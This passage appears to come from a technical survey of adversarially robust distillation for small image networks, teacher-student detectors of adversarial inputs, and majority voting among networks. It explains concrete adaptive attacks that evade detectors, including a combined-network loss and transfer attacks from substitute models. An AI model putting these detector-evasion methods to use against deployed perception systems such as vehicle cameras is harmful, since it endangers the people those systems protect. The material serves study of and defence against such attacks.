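| Teacher-favourable examples | 82.96% | 52.46% | 82.19% | 50.86% |

The methods in the first four rows use no teacher. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that uses the true label only on clean images and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's output. Squeeze training uses both low-loss and high-loss images within the bound.

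Every form of distillation improves on plain adversarial training, by 2 to 4.4 percentage points for ResNet-18. But the teacher was trained by squeeze training, which a developer could also apply directly to the small network. Compared with doing that, ARD adds nothing for ResNet-18, and the best method adds 2.45 points. MobileNet-V2 gains more, between 0.9 and 3.7 points, which suggests that the teacher matters more when the student is weaker. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the best method added 2.45 points for ResNet-18 and 3.0 for MobileNet-V2.

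The differences among the recent methods are smaller. Teacher-favourable examples beat AdaAD by 0.44 points on ResNet-18, or 44 of the 10,000 test images. Li and colleagues don't report how much this result varies between training runs. The student's clean accuracy was also 1.3 points lower than with AdaAD.

Other laboratories have mostly measured an effect of similar size, but *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where it disappears. Its ARD student beat an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under a 20-step gradient attack, 50.71% to 49.68%, but lost under AutoAttack, a more demanding test, 45.78% to 46.63%. The paper's own method, which uses a different attack during training, reached 47.75%. A gain of a point or two can therefore depend on the choice of evaluation attack.

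The gains do not appear to come from gradient masking, the flaw that made defensive distillation fail. When Li and colleagues attacked their student with images computed by gradient attacks on three other robust networks, it kept about 66% accuracy. A direct gradient attack lowered its accuracy to 56.47%. If gradient masking were the cause, the transferred images would often lower accuracy more than the direct attack.

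Small networks remain less robust than large ones even after distillation. Takahashi and colleagues used a 46-million-parameter teacher to train students of four sizes, training them to match the teacher's internal features as well as its outputs. The students' AutoAttack accuracy was 53.52% with 21 million parameters, 51.78% with 11 million, 48.82% with 5 million and 44.29% with 1 million.

Each device may need a student of its own size, and training them all separately takes a lot of computation. Mousavi and colleagues therefore train one adjustable network that contains more than $10^{19}$ possible students, all sharing weights. They start with the largest and gradually include smaller ones, using RSLAD's loss throughout, and report that this reduces computation 60-fold. The gradual schedule is needed because, when students were sampled at random, even the most accurate one was about 13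 points less accurate than an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

### Adding a teacher for clean images

Robust training lowers accuracy on clean images, from about 95% to 83% for ResNet-18 in the table above. Some researchers have tried to recover part of the loss by using two teachers, a robust one for attacked images and an ordinary one for clean images. One such method, B-MTARD, which Takahashi and colleagues tested against their own designs, adjusts the weight on each teacher during training so that the student learns from both at a similar pace. It also adjusts the temperature of each teacher's output so that neither teacher is much more confident than the student.

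In the B-MTARD paper's tests, the method reached 89.52% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about six points above plain adversarial training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.12%, below the 47.76% of plain adversarial training. Testing with only the one-step attack would have missed this weakness, since B-MTARD scored 60.31% against that attack, close to the best of the ten methods compared.

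Takahashi and colleagues' own two-teacher student copies internal features from both teachers. It reached 84.02% clean accuracy and 51.89% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.62% and 51.78% with the robust teacher alone, but took about one and a half times as long to train. When they added B-MTARD's balancing rules, clean accuracy rose to 86.77% and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 47.14%. The second teacher mostly lets a developer choose how much robustness to trade for clean accuracy. With the 1-million-parameter student, adding it raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered AutoAttack accuracy slightly.

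### Students with proven robustness

If all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on an image, a better one might still succeed. Certified training aims for networks whose outputs a program can prove correct for every change within the bound. A common method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$ for each pixel and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer, up to the logits. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class, no attack within the bound can succeed. The ranges widen at each layer, so robust networks usually fail this test even on images that no such attack can make them misclassify.

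Melis and colleagues combine this with a teacher. Their loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta^*)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

where $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the cross-entropy loss computed from the worst logit differences that the ranges allow. The teacher teaches resistance to actual attacks, and the second term keeps the ranges narrow enough for a proof.

With a bound of 2 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, the student was provably correct on 65.08% of images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.39%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher, but the proving program could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds. At the usual bound of 8, the student was provably correct on 35.84% of images, and its clean accuracy was 53.69%, compared with the teacher's 73.55%.

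The closest method without a teacher is the earlier MTL-IBP, which has the same two-part loss but uses the true label in the first part. Its networks were provably correct on 64.41% and 35.41% of images at the two bounds, so the teacher adds about half a percentage point. SortNet, a network with a specialised design, was provably correct on 40.39% at the larger bound without a teacher. Melis and colleagues gave the teacher and student the same architecture, so their experiments do not test whether a small network can learn provable robustness from a large one.

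### When a stronger teacher gives a weaker student

Lee and Chung found that a more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. They trained a ResNet-18 student with each of the fifteen public classifiers as its teacher. The table shows results for four of these teachers, with RSLAD as the distillation method. The fourth column shows how far the student's accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack fell from its best point in training to the end of training.

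| Teacher's parameters | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's fall from its best | Attacks that transfer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |
| 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |
| 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |

A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, a good method that uses no teacher, reached 46.46%. The strongest teacher's student scored lower than that, while the student of a teacher almost 17 points weaker scored nearly 6 points higher.

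In 2021, Zi and colleagues found that the student improved as the teacher grew to moderately larger than the student, then got worse as the teacher grew further. They called this robust saturation. The usual explanation was a capacity gap, meaning that a small network cannot imitate a function as complicated as the one a much larger network computes.

Lee and Chung's results do not fit this well. The 267-million-parameter teacher produced a good student, while a 36-million-parameter teacher produced the worst of the fifteen. Another teacher with the same 36-million-parameter design but different training produced a student that reached 49.56%. One teacher was itself a ResNet-18, so it had no capacity advantage, and its student reached only 45.33%.

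They propose a different measure. For each training image, compute one attack $\delta_S$ against the student and another $\delta_T$ against the teacher, then show the teacher the student's attack. The attack counts as transferable if

$$\text{KL}\big(p_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,p_T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \text{KL}\big(p_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,p_T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

The teacher's response to the student's attack must be at least as close to its response under its own worst attack as to its response on the clean image. The teacher has to become unsure in roughly the way its own attack would make it unsure, but it does not have to misclassify the image. If the student's attack leaves the teacher as confident as before, the teacher's output gives little information about why the image was hard for the student.

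Across the fifteen teachers, the RSLAD student's AutoAttack accuracy has a correlation of about 0.90 with the share of transferable attacks and about −0.2 with the teacher's own robustness. The share of transferable attacks is of limited use for choosing a teacher, because Lee and Chung measured transfer using the distilled students themselves. It therefore reflects how the distillation went and is not available beforehand.

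Lee and Chung attribute the damage to overconfident teachers. Teachers with few transferable attacks assign nearly all their probability to one class even on attacked images, so their soft labels are hardly softer than true labels. Their students then show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. To test whether overconfidence was the cause, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into a good teacher's output. The students overfitted more and became steadily less stable, meaning that two students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more on attacked test images.

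### Giving confident answers less weight

The remedy follows from the diagnosis. Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's attacked image:

$$w_i = H\big(p_T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and rises as the probability spreads out. With three classes, an image given probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.22, while one given 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, so the second image would count more than four times as much. Using entropy avoids attacking the teacher, which would be slow. Lee and Chung derive a formula linking entropy to transferability, but they concede that it guarantees nothing when the teacher is very confident. The remedy is meant for that situation, so the evidence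 for SAAD comes from its results.

The results are good with the teachers that had failed. With the 366-million-parameter teacher, the ResNet-18 student rose from 44.94% under the best earlier method, IGDM, to 50.34%. With the 36-million-parameter teacher, it rose from 44.76% to 50.35%. These figures are averages over three training runs. MobileNet-V2 gained 6.3 and 3.5 points. The gain was 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with slightly larger images. The students also did better against three attacks that only query the network, and those attacks were weaker than AutoAttack, which is further evidence against masking.

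With a teacher that already worked well, SAAD made almost no difference (52.69% against 52.55%). With the strongest teacher, SAAD improved the student to 50.34%, still about three points below the 53.45% that IGDM reached with the 46-million-parameter teacher. A developer who can choose among teachers gains more from choosing a good one than from using SAAD's reweighting with a bad one.

### Training images a small network cannot learn

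The 2025 paper did not explain why some teachers' confidence does harm. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, published at the ICML machine learning conference, Lee and Chung (2026) call the shortage of transferable attacks a symptom and look for the cause in the training images.

Researchers trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and stopped each network at its most robust point. They call the images that all 60 networks got wrong "robustly unlearnable". Out of 50,000 images, 8,979 were robustly unlearnable for MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for a WideResNet, the largest network tested. Since larger networks learn most of the images that smaller ones cannot, the failures are not due to the images alone.

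Their theory explains what happens when a confident teacher labels such an image. It uses a simplified task with two classes, where each image contains either a feature $u$ that the student can represent or a feature $v$ that it cannot, along with random noise. Let $z$ be the student's margin in favour of the correct class on the attacked image, $t$ the teacher's margin on the clean one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a margin into a probability. The slope of the distillation loss is then

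$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - \sigma(t)$$

Suppose the image contains $v$, which the student cannot use. If the teacher cannot use it either, the teacher gives $t=0$ and a probability of one half. The student already outputs about one half, so the slope is near zero and the student learns almost nothing from the image. If the teacher recognises $v$, it gives a probability near 1, and the loss keeps pushing the student's margin upwards. The student can increase its margin only by memorising the noise in that image.

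An attacker can exploit this by adding the memorised noise pattern to a new image, which can outweigh the feature $u$ that the student learned properly. Lee and Chung prove that, under their assumptions, the student of the uncertain teacher has a robust test error near zero, while the student of the confident teacher has an error of at least about one half, which is no better than guessing.

A true label gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, so the theory predicts that training with a very confident teacher will work about as well as plain adversarial training. This is consistent with the earlier paper's figures, in which students trained with the 36-million-parameter teacher by ARD, IAD and RSLAD ended between 40.57% and 40.79%, compared with 40.85% for plain adversarial training. The strong teachers look harmful mainly when their students are compared with those trained by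 TRADES, which is a better baseline.

The assumptions are restrictive because the student has two layers, is built so that it cannot detect $v$, and is trained on attacks that affect only the part of the image that carries the feature. Lee and Chung therefore tested the idea on real images, replacing up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in a training set with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, plain adversarial training and distillation from a confident teacher both got worse, while distillation from an uncertain teacher stayed stable.

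The older explanation compared the sizes of the two networks. In the new one, the student's capacity determines which images are unlearnable, and the teacher's confidence on those images determines whether they do harm. This still doesn't easily explain why the ResNet-18 teacher had a poor student, since a network of the same design should not recognise features that its student can't represent. A teacher could also be overconfident because it has memorised its own training images. In another of the 2026 experiments, a network overfitted more when taught by an overfitted copy of itself, and less when taught by a copy from earlier in training. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) had already reported that students were most robust when the teacher's training stopped early.

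This gives a practical test for choosing a teacher before distillation. A small network is trained adversarially, and each candidate teacher is attacked on the training images that this network gets wrong at its best point in training. The preferred teacher is the one whose predictions on the attacked images have the highest average entropy. Lee and Chung compared two teachers, with entropies of 0.059 and 1.882 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.30), across five distillation methods. The students' AutoAttack accuracy averaged 40.68% with the low-entropy teacher and 50.59% with the high-entropy one. With the same teacher, switching methods changed accuracy by at most 5.5 points.

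Part of that ten-point gap comes from training for too long. Under a 20-step gradient attack, the confident teacher's students finished 12.5 points behind, after falling 7.2 points from their best. When both groups were at their best, the gap was about 5.8 points. A developer who saves the network at its peak would therefore avoid over half the gap without changing the teacher.

### From small photographs to street scenes

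Every accuracy figure in this section comes from classifying small images, mostly CIFAR photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. None of these experiments segmented a street scene, detected objects or used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The only link to segmentation is an attack that Zou and colleagues adapted from one that treats correctly and wrongly classified pixels differently. Their version applies this distinction to whole images. Its early steps concentrate on images that the network still classifies correctly, and later steps give more weight to those it already misclassifies.

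The losses are easy to apply to segmentation pixel by pixel, but the gains may not carry over. A ResNet-18 student with an uncertain teacher does well partly because it leaves some of the training images unfitted, and about a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for it. In street scenes, the pixels that a small network leaves unfitted might belong to distant or partly hidden pedestrians, and these errors would barely lower mIoU.

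Changes in image quality are also a concern for outdoor cameras. Lee and Chung tested their SAAD student on attacked images from shifted conditions, including noise and blur. Its robust accuracy on these was 35.36%, compared with 50.35% under AutoAttack on the ordinary test images. Against six types of attack not used in training, including larger perturbations, it averaged 27.19%. The other distillation methods did worse on both tests, with ARD scoring 25.87% and 18.25% respectively.

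## Disagreement between teacher and student as an alarm

Adversarial distillation trains a student to match its teacher even on attacked images. A detector can instead use a student trained to match the teacher only on normal images. Their outputs should then differ more on an unusual image, and a large enough difference can trigger an alarm. Training needs no labels and, in principle, no examples of attacks.

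### Scoring the mismatch

The method comes from factory inspection, where defective parts are too rare to train a network on. In *Uninformed Students*, Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) looked for flaws such as scratches or missing print in photographs of manufactured goods. Their teacher network converts the patch around each pixel into 128 numbers, called features. Several student networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn to reproduce those features on photographs of flawless items. The training loss is the squared distance between a student's features and the teacher's, averaged over the image. The students never learn what the teacher outputs for damaged areas, so they should predict those outputs wrongly and disagree with each other.

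The score combines the two effects. At a given pixel, let $t$ be the teacher's features after rescaling, $s_m$ the prediction of student $m$ out of $M$, and $\bar{s}$ the average prediction. The error $e$ and the variance $v$ are

$$e = \|\bar{s}-t\|^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\|s_m\|^2 - \|\bar{s}\|^2$$

and the anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{e-\mu_e}{\sigma_e} + \frac{v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

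where the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from flawless images kept out of training. Suppose the error on such images averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An error of 3.5 then adds 3 to the score. To turn the score into an alarm, the developer picks a threshold that only a chosen share of clean images exceeds, for example 1%.

Bergmann and colleagues tested this on more than 5,000 images of fifteen kinds of object and texture. Their method scored 0.857 and the best alternative 0.790, on a scale where 1 means the flagged regions match the real flaws perfectly. Combining three patch sizes raised the score to 0.914. Patch size matters because a small scratch barely changes the features of a large patch, so the students still predict those features well.

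In a further test, the students trained on a single class and then had to flag images of the other nine. An image from another class received a higher score than a normal one 99% of the time with handwritten digits, but only 82% of the time with CIFAR-10 photographs, which vary much more within a class. The method may also work less well on street scenes, because they vary more than pictures of bottles on a production line.

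### From damaged goods to attacked images

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, applies the method to adversarial inputs. The main change is that the teacher is now the classifier under attack, a ResNet-18. An attack that changes the classifier's answer has to disturb its features, and students trained only on clean images should fail to reproduce those disturbed features. Rojas used ten much simpler networks with a different design as students, because students that resemble the teacher too closely might also reproduce its response to an attack.

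Rojas averages the students' individual errors instead of taking the error of their average. This equals $e+v$, so disagreement among the students counts twice. Averaging over all pixels then gives one score per image. The students train only on clean images, but Rojas used images attacked with the one-step method to choose which trained weights to keep. This step is optional, according to the thesis, but it gave the reported detectors some indirect exposure to attacks.

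The table shows how well the method detected a 20-step gradient attack by an attacker who didn't know about the detector. SVHN is a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. The detection rates are averages over thresholds that give 0 to 20% false alarms, converted from the partial areas that Rojas reports. Random guessing would score 10%. The last column gives the rate for an older detector that uses only the classifier and measures how far its internal features lie from those typical of each class.

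| Images | Classifier accuracy under attack, bound 8 | Teacher-student detection, bound 8 | Teacher-student detection, bound 32 | Single-network detection, bound 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | 3.4% | 92% | 100% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 44% | 99% | 84% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 12% | 34% | 77% |

On ImageNet at a bound of 8, the attack fooled the classifier every time, and the teacher-student detector did little better than guessing. Of the four datasets, ImageNet is the closest to what a vehicle's camera records, and 8 is a typical bound for attacks on street scenes. The older detector did far better on the same test, but the two aren't directly comparable because the older one uses examples of one-step attacks to learn how much weight to give each layer.

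Rojas's explanation is that the students have to learn the whole mapping from image to features, which gets harder as images become more varied, whereas the older detector only has to describe the features. Larger students might close the gap, but Rojas lacked the computing power to try them on ImageNet. The thesis reports a single training run on that dataset, with hardly any tuning.

The thesis also describes a related detector, published by Park and Kang in 2024, that does train on attacks. Its student is given an attacked image and learns to output the teacher's features for the clean original. ARD pairs the images in the same way, but for a different purpose. At run time, an attack distorts the teacher's features but barely changes the student's, so the gap between them widens. However, detectors trained on one kind of attack often miss others.

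### Comparing outputs instead of features

A simpler alarm would compare only the final outputs. For segmentation, it could use the KL divergence between the two networks' class probabilities at each pixel, or count the pixels where their classes differ. Such an alarm is easy to interpret because it can show, for example, where one network labels a pedestrian and the other labels road. However, it misses any disturbance that leaves both outputs unchanged. The feature score can detect these disturbances. On MNIST, it flagged essentially every attacked digit at a bound of 8, even though the classifier still identified 99% of them correctly. Those alarms are useful if the system needs to know about failed attacks, and a nuisance otherwise.

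Comparing outputs misses any attack that fools both networks in the same way, which is a particular risk when the student was trained on the teacher's outputs. Lee and Chung's most robust students tended to be those for which attacks crafted against the student also fooled the teacher, so the pairs best suited to adversarial distillation may be poorly suited to raising an alarm. If the alarm compares features instead, the attacker has to match hundreds of numbers per patch rather than just the winning class.

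Feature squeezing compares two outputs from a single network. The network classifies both the original image and a simplified version of it, and a large difference between the predictions counts as a sign of attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reports that a stronger attack later broke this detector.

Both kinds of comparison can miss the erasure of a distant pedestrian if they average over the whole frame, because so few pixels change that the score barely moves. A detector for street scenes would need to look for the region with the most disagreement, as Bergmann and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel map allows, or count pedestrian pixels separately.

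### Detectors that need only one network

Uncertainty-based detection looks for signs of uncertainty in the segmentation itself, so it needs no second network. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, compute the entropy of the class probabilities at each pixel, along with two similar measures of how close the decision was. They average these over the image and add the mean probability of each class, which gives 22 numbers for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. A small classifier uses these numbers to label the image clean or attacked. The simplest version applies a threshold to the average entropy. The method extends the one in *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), and the 2024 paper also tests a small network that takes the full entropy map as input.

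Maag and colleagues tested five segmentation networks against a wide range of attacks. The trained versions of the detector learned from only one weak attack, with a bound of 2, which was not used in testing. Across all networks and attacks, the detector's accuracy averaged 89.36%. That figure is somewhat higher than could be expected in practice, because it was calculated with the best threshold for the test images, which nobody would know in advance.

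The detector worked well against attacks that delete a single class. On DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, it rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one in 80 to 100% of random pairs, depending on the attack and the version of the detector. It worked badly against an untargeted iterated attack that made the network mislabel large areas with high confidence. The detector relies on high entropy, which indicates uncertain predictions, so it can miss attacks that don't make the network's predictions uncertain.

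*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) proposes a detector built on ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, but it adds little evidence because it reports neither the share of attacks caught nor the false-alarm rate. Most of its attack measurements show damage to the segmentation, with mIoU falling from 1.00 to 0.48 at the weakest attack strength and to 0.10 at the strongest. The perfect starting score suggests that the segmentation was compared with the network's own output on unattacked images rather than with true labels. Validation accuracy jumps between values such as 0.7 and 1.0 from one round of training to the next, which would fit a very small validation set.

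### False alarms at 20 frames a second

Maag and colleagues also measure detection with the threshold set so that 5% of clean images raise an alarm, which they describe as a safety-critical measure. At 20 frames a second, that averages one false alarm a second. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, which still means a false alarm every five seconds. Some of Rojas's results use a 10% rate, or two false alarms a second.

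How many false alarms a vehicle could tolerate depends on what it does after each one. Several an hour might be acceptable if the vehicle only relies less on the camera for a moment, but even one an hour would be dangerous if it triggers hard braking. An hour of driving contains 72,000 frames, so one false alarm an hour requires a rate of about 0.0014% per frame, about 3,600 times lower than 5%. One false alarm in a thousand hours requires a rate of about 0.0000014%.

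Existing test sets are too small to measure rates this low. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.2%, or 144 an hour. In Rojas's 10,000 clean images, a single false alarm is a rate of about seven an hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour, a tester would need roughly 216,000 independent clean frames with no false alarms. Attacks are also rare. If one hour of driving in 10,000 contained an attack, a detector with one false alarm an hour would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

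The system can reduce false reactions by responding only when five frames in a row raise an alarm. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame and occurred in 5% of frames, five in a row would occur about once in 47 hours of driving. Waiting for five frames delays the reaction by a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres.

But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so an odd-looking lorry that raises a false alarm in one frame will probably raise another 50 milliseconds later. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is still 5% overall but rises to 90% immediately after another one. Runs of five then occur about 236 times an hour, or once every 15 seconds. Pooling removes brief false alarms but leaves those caused by unfamiliar scenes, which a detector trained on normal images is prone to raise. To reduce those, the students would need training data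 that covers rain, snow, low sun and roadworks. The benefit of pooling depends almost entirely on how strongly false alarms cluster in real driving, which none of the published results above show.

Pooling also affects the detection of real attacks. If detections are independent across frames, a detector that catches 90% of attacked frames would almost certainly flag five in a row during a two-second attack, while one that catches 44% would do so only about 30% of the time. An attacker who knew the rule and controlled the camera data could also keep the count below five by leaving every fifth frame untouched, but the pedestrian would then reappear four times a second.

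### An attacker who includes the detector

The attacks discussed so far did not try to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers, both with and without knowledge of the defence. Even without that knowledge, they found six of the ten much less effective than their designers believed, because they used a stronger attack than the original tests had. When they designed an attack for each detector, they defeated all ten.

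Their approach for a separate detector network treats the classifier and the detector as one larger classifier. Let $Z_i$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes and $Z_D$ the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm. The combined network has one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G_i(x) = \begin{cases} Z_i(x) & i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_j(x) & i = N+1\end{cases}$$

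When the detector raises an alarm, the extra class gets the highest logit. An ordinary targeted attack on $G$ therefore has to both reach the wrong class and keep the detector from raising an alarm. The table gives results for six of the ten, where distortion is the Euclidean distance from the original image.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds, with 10% more distortion |
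| Separate detector network | Detects 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds, with about 10% more distortion |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evades it, with 34% more distortion |
| Density of the last hidden layer's features | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evades it on MNIST, with 86% more distortion |
| Uncertainty under random dropout | Detects 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with 80% more distortion on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10 |
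| Blurring the image first | Removes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

Dropout uncertainty held up best. It runs the classifier about 30 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary, much as Bergmann and colleagues measure the variance among students. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it using the combined network above, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images because the loss was too poorly scaled for gradient descent to work well. They then attacked many fixed versions of the randomised network at once and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared fairly robust. Even with five times the distortion, a person could not see the changes to the CIFAR-10 images.

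Keeping the detector secret, as Maag and colleagues assume, may not help much. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data to build a substitute for the classifier with the extra class, and 98% of the attacks computed on the substitute also fooled the original. Attacks on the detector that reads inner layers transferred between two copies of it 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat more distortion. An attacker without access to an entropy detector can still guess that it responds to entropy, and can add a term to the loss that rewards confident wrong answers.

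At least one teacher-student detector has faced an attacker of this kind. Rojas gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the students and the score. In substance the attacker minimises

$$\text{CE}\big(y',\,f(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,A(x+\delta)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ the wrong class the attacker wants and $\alpha$ the weight on avoiding detection. (The thesis prints a minus sign before the score, which would reward being caught, but the attack's success on CIFAR-10 suggests that the experiments used the right sign.) Rojas tried twelve values of $\alpha$, with 20 steps each and a bound of about 25 brightness levels. An attack counted as successful if it fooled the classifier and stayed below a threshold set for 10% false alarms.

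On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack usually got past both the teacher-student detector and the three detectors it was compared with. On MNIST, it failed against all four. On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the teacher-student detector and almost always against the other three. The thesis's abstract claims that the method was the only one to remain robust on two of the four datasets, but the results support this only for SVHN.

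On SVHN, the attacker apparently struggled to move the teacher's features far enough to change the class while keeping the students in agreement with it. But the attack was fairly light. Rojas used no random restarts and argued that more steps would be impractical, since trying all twelve weights already took about 100 seconds per image on one graphics card. That would seriously hinder someone altering live video, but not someone who spends a week preparing a sticker or a universal pattern. The anomaly score also varies by orders of magnitude, and Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout failed because its loss was badly scaled. A better-designed attack might therefore succeed on SVHN more than 20% of the time.

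## Voting among several networks

When a teacher and a student disagree, a third network can break the tie if the system accepts any class that at least two of the three output. Researchers call this N-version machine learning, after N-version programming, an older practice in which separate teams write the same program and a voter compares the results. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes such a system and recommends models that differ in design or training data.

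The argument for voting assumes that an attacker has to fool a majority of the networks to change the result, and that the networks fail independently. If both assumptions hold, the majority is wrong less often than any single network.

### The arithmetic of a two-out-of-three vote

Suppose each of three networks is wrong on a share $p$ of inputs, and their failures are independent. The vote fails if exactly two networks are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

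$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

At $p = 0.1$ this comes to 0.028, so the vote fails about a quarter as often as one network. The advantage grows as the networks improve, and at $p = 0.001$ the vote fails about three times in a million. At $p = 0.5$ the vote is no better than one network, and above that it is worse. Three networks that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a vote that is wrong 65% of the time. Undefended networks fail on nearly every input under a white-box attack, so a vote among them helps only if an attack on one leaves the others mostly right.

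Now suppose that half of each network's failures come from one shared cause, a common-mode failure. The cause affects 5% of inputs and makes all three networks wrong. On the other 95%, each network fails separately with probability 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526, which keeps its overall failure rate at 0.1. The vote then fails with probability

$$0.05 + 0.95\,\big(3\times0.0526^2 - 2\times0.0526^3\big) \approx 0.058$$

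This failure rate is twice what it would be if the networks failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, which voting cannot remove. Voting loses even more of its benefit when the networks are more accurate. If each network is wrong on one input in a thousand and half of those failures are shared, the vote fails on about one input in two thousand, compared with three in a million if the failures were independent.

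Even 0.058 flatters the defence, because it is an average over inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker looks for the inputs on which the networks fail together. Let $m_i$ be the margin by which network $i$ prefers the correct class, negative when the network is wrong. The vote loses the correct answer when at least two of the three margins are negative, which is the same as the middle one being negative. The attacker therefore solves

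$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \text{median}\big(m_1(x+\delta),\,m_2(x+\delta),\,m_3(x+\delta)\big)$$

and needs only one perturbation within the bound that brings the result below zero. It doesn't matter how rarely a random input would land there. The attacker can also concentrate on whichever two networks are easiest to fool together.

Voting makes it harder for an attacker to force a particular wrong output, because the attacker has to move two networks to the same class. The transferred pattern of Metzen and colleagues mostly failed to do this. If two fooled networks output different wrong classes, there is no majority, so the system can detect a problem but can't give an answer.

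Whether an attacker must fool a majority also depends on the voting rule. Many ensembles average the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose two networks correctly favour pedestrian, with probabilities of 0.55 for pedestrian and 0.45 for road, while a third, under attack, gives road 0.99. The average for road is 0.63, so the ensemble chooses road even though only one network was fooled.

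### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers relied on separately written programs failing independently before neural networks were common. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long. Swedish State Railways used a similar method for its signals, which turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems only needed to detect a fault, because each had a safe state to fall back on.

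Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

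The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, based on the statistic Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some combinations would have made poor voting panels. Program 7 failed 71 tests, and programs 12 and 14 failed all of them too. A vote on the complete outputs of these three could not have been right more often than program 7 alone. Program 7 came from Virginia and the other two from California, so a shared classroom does not explain their shared failures.

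The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

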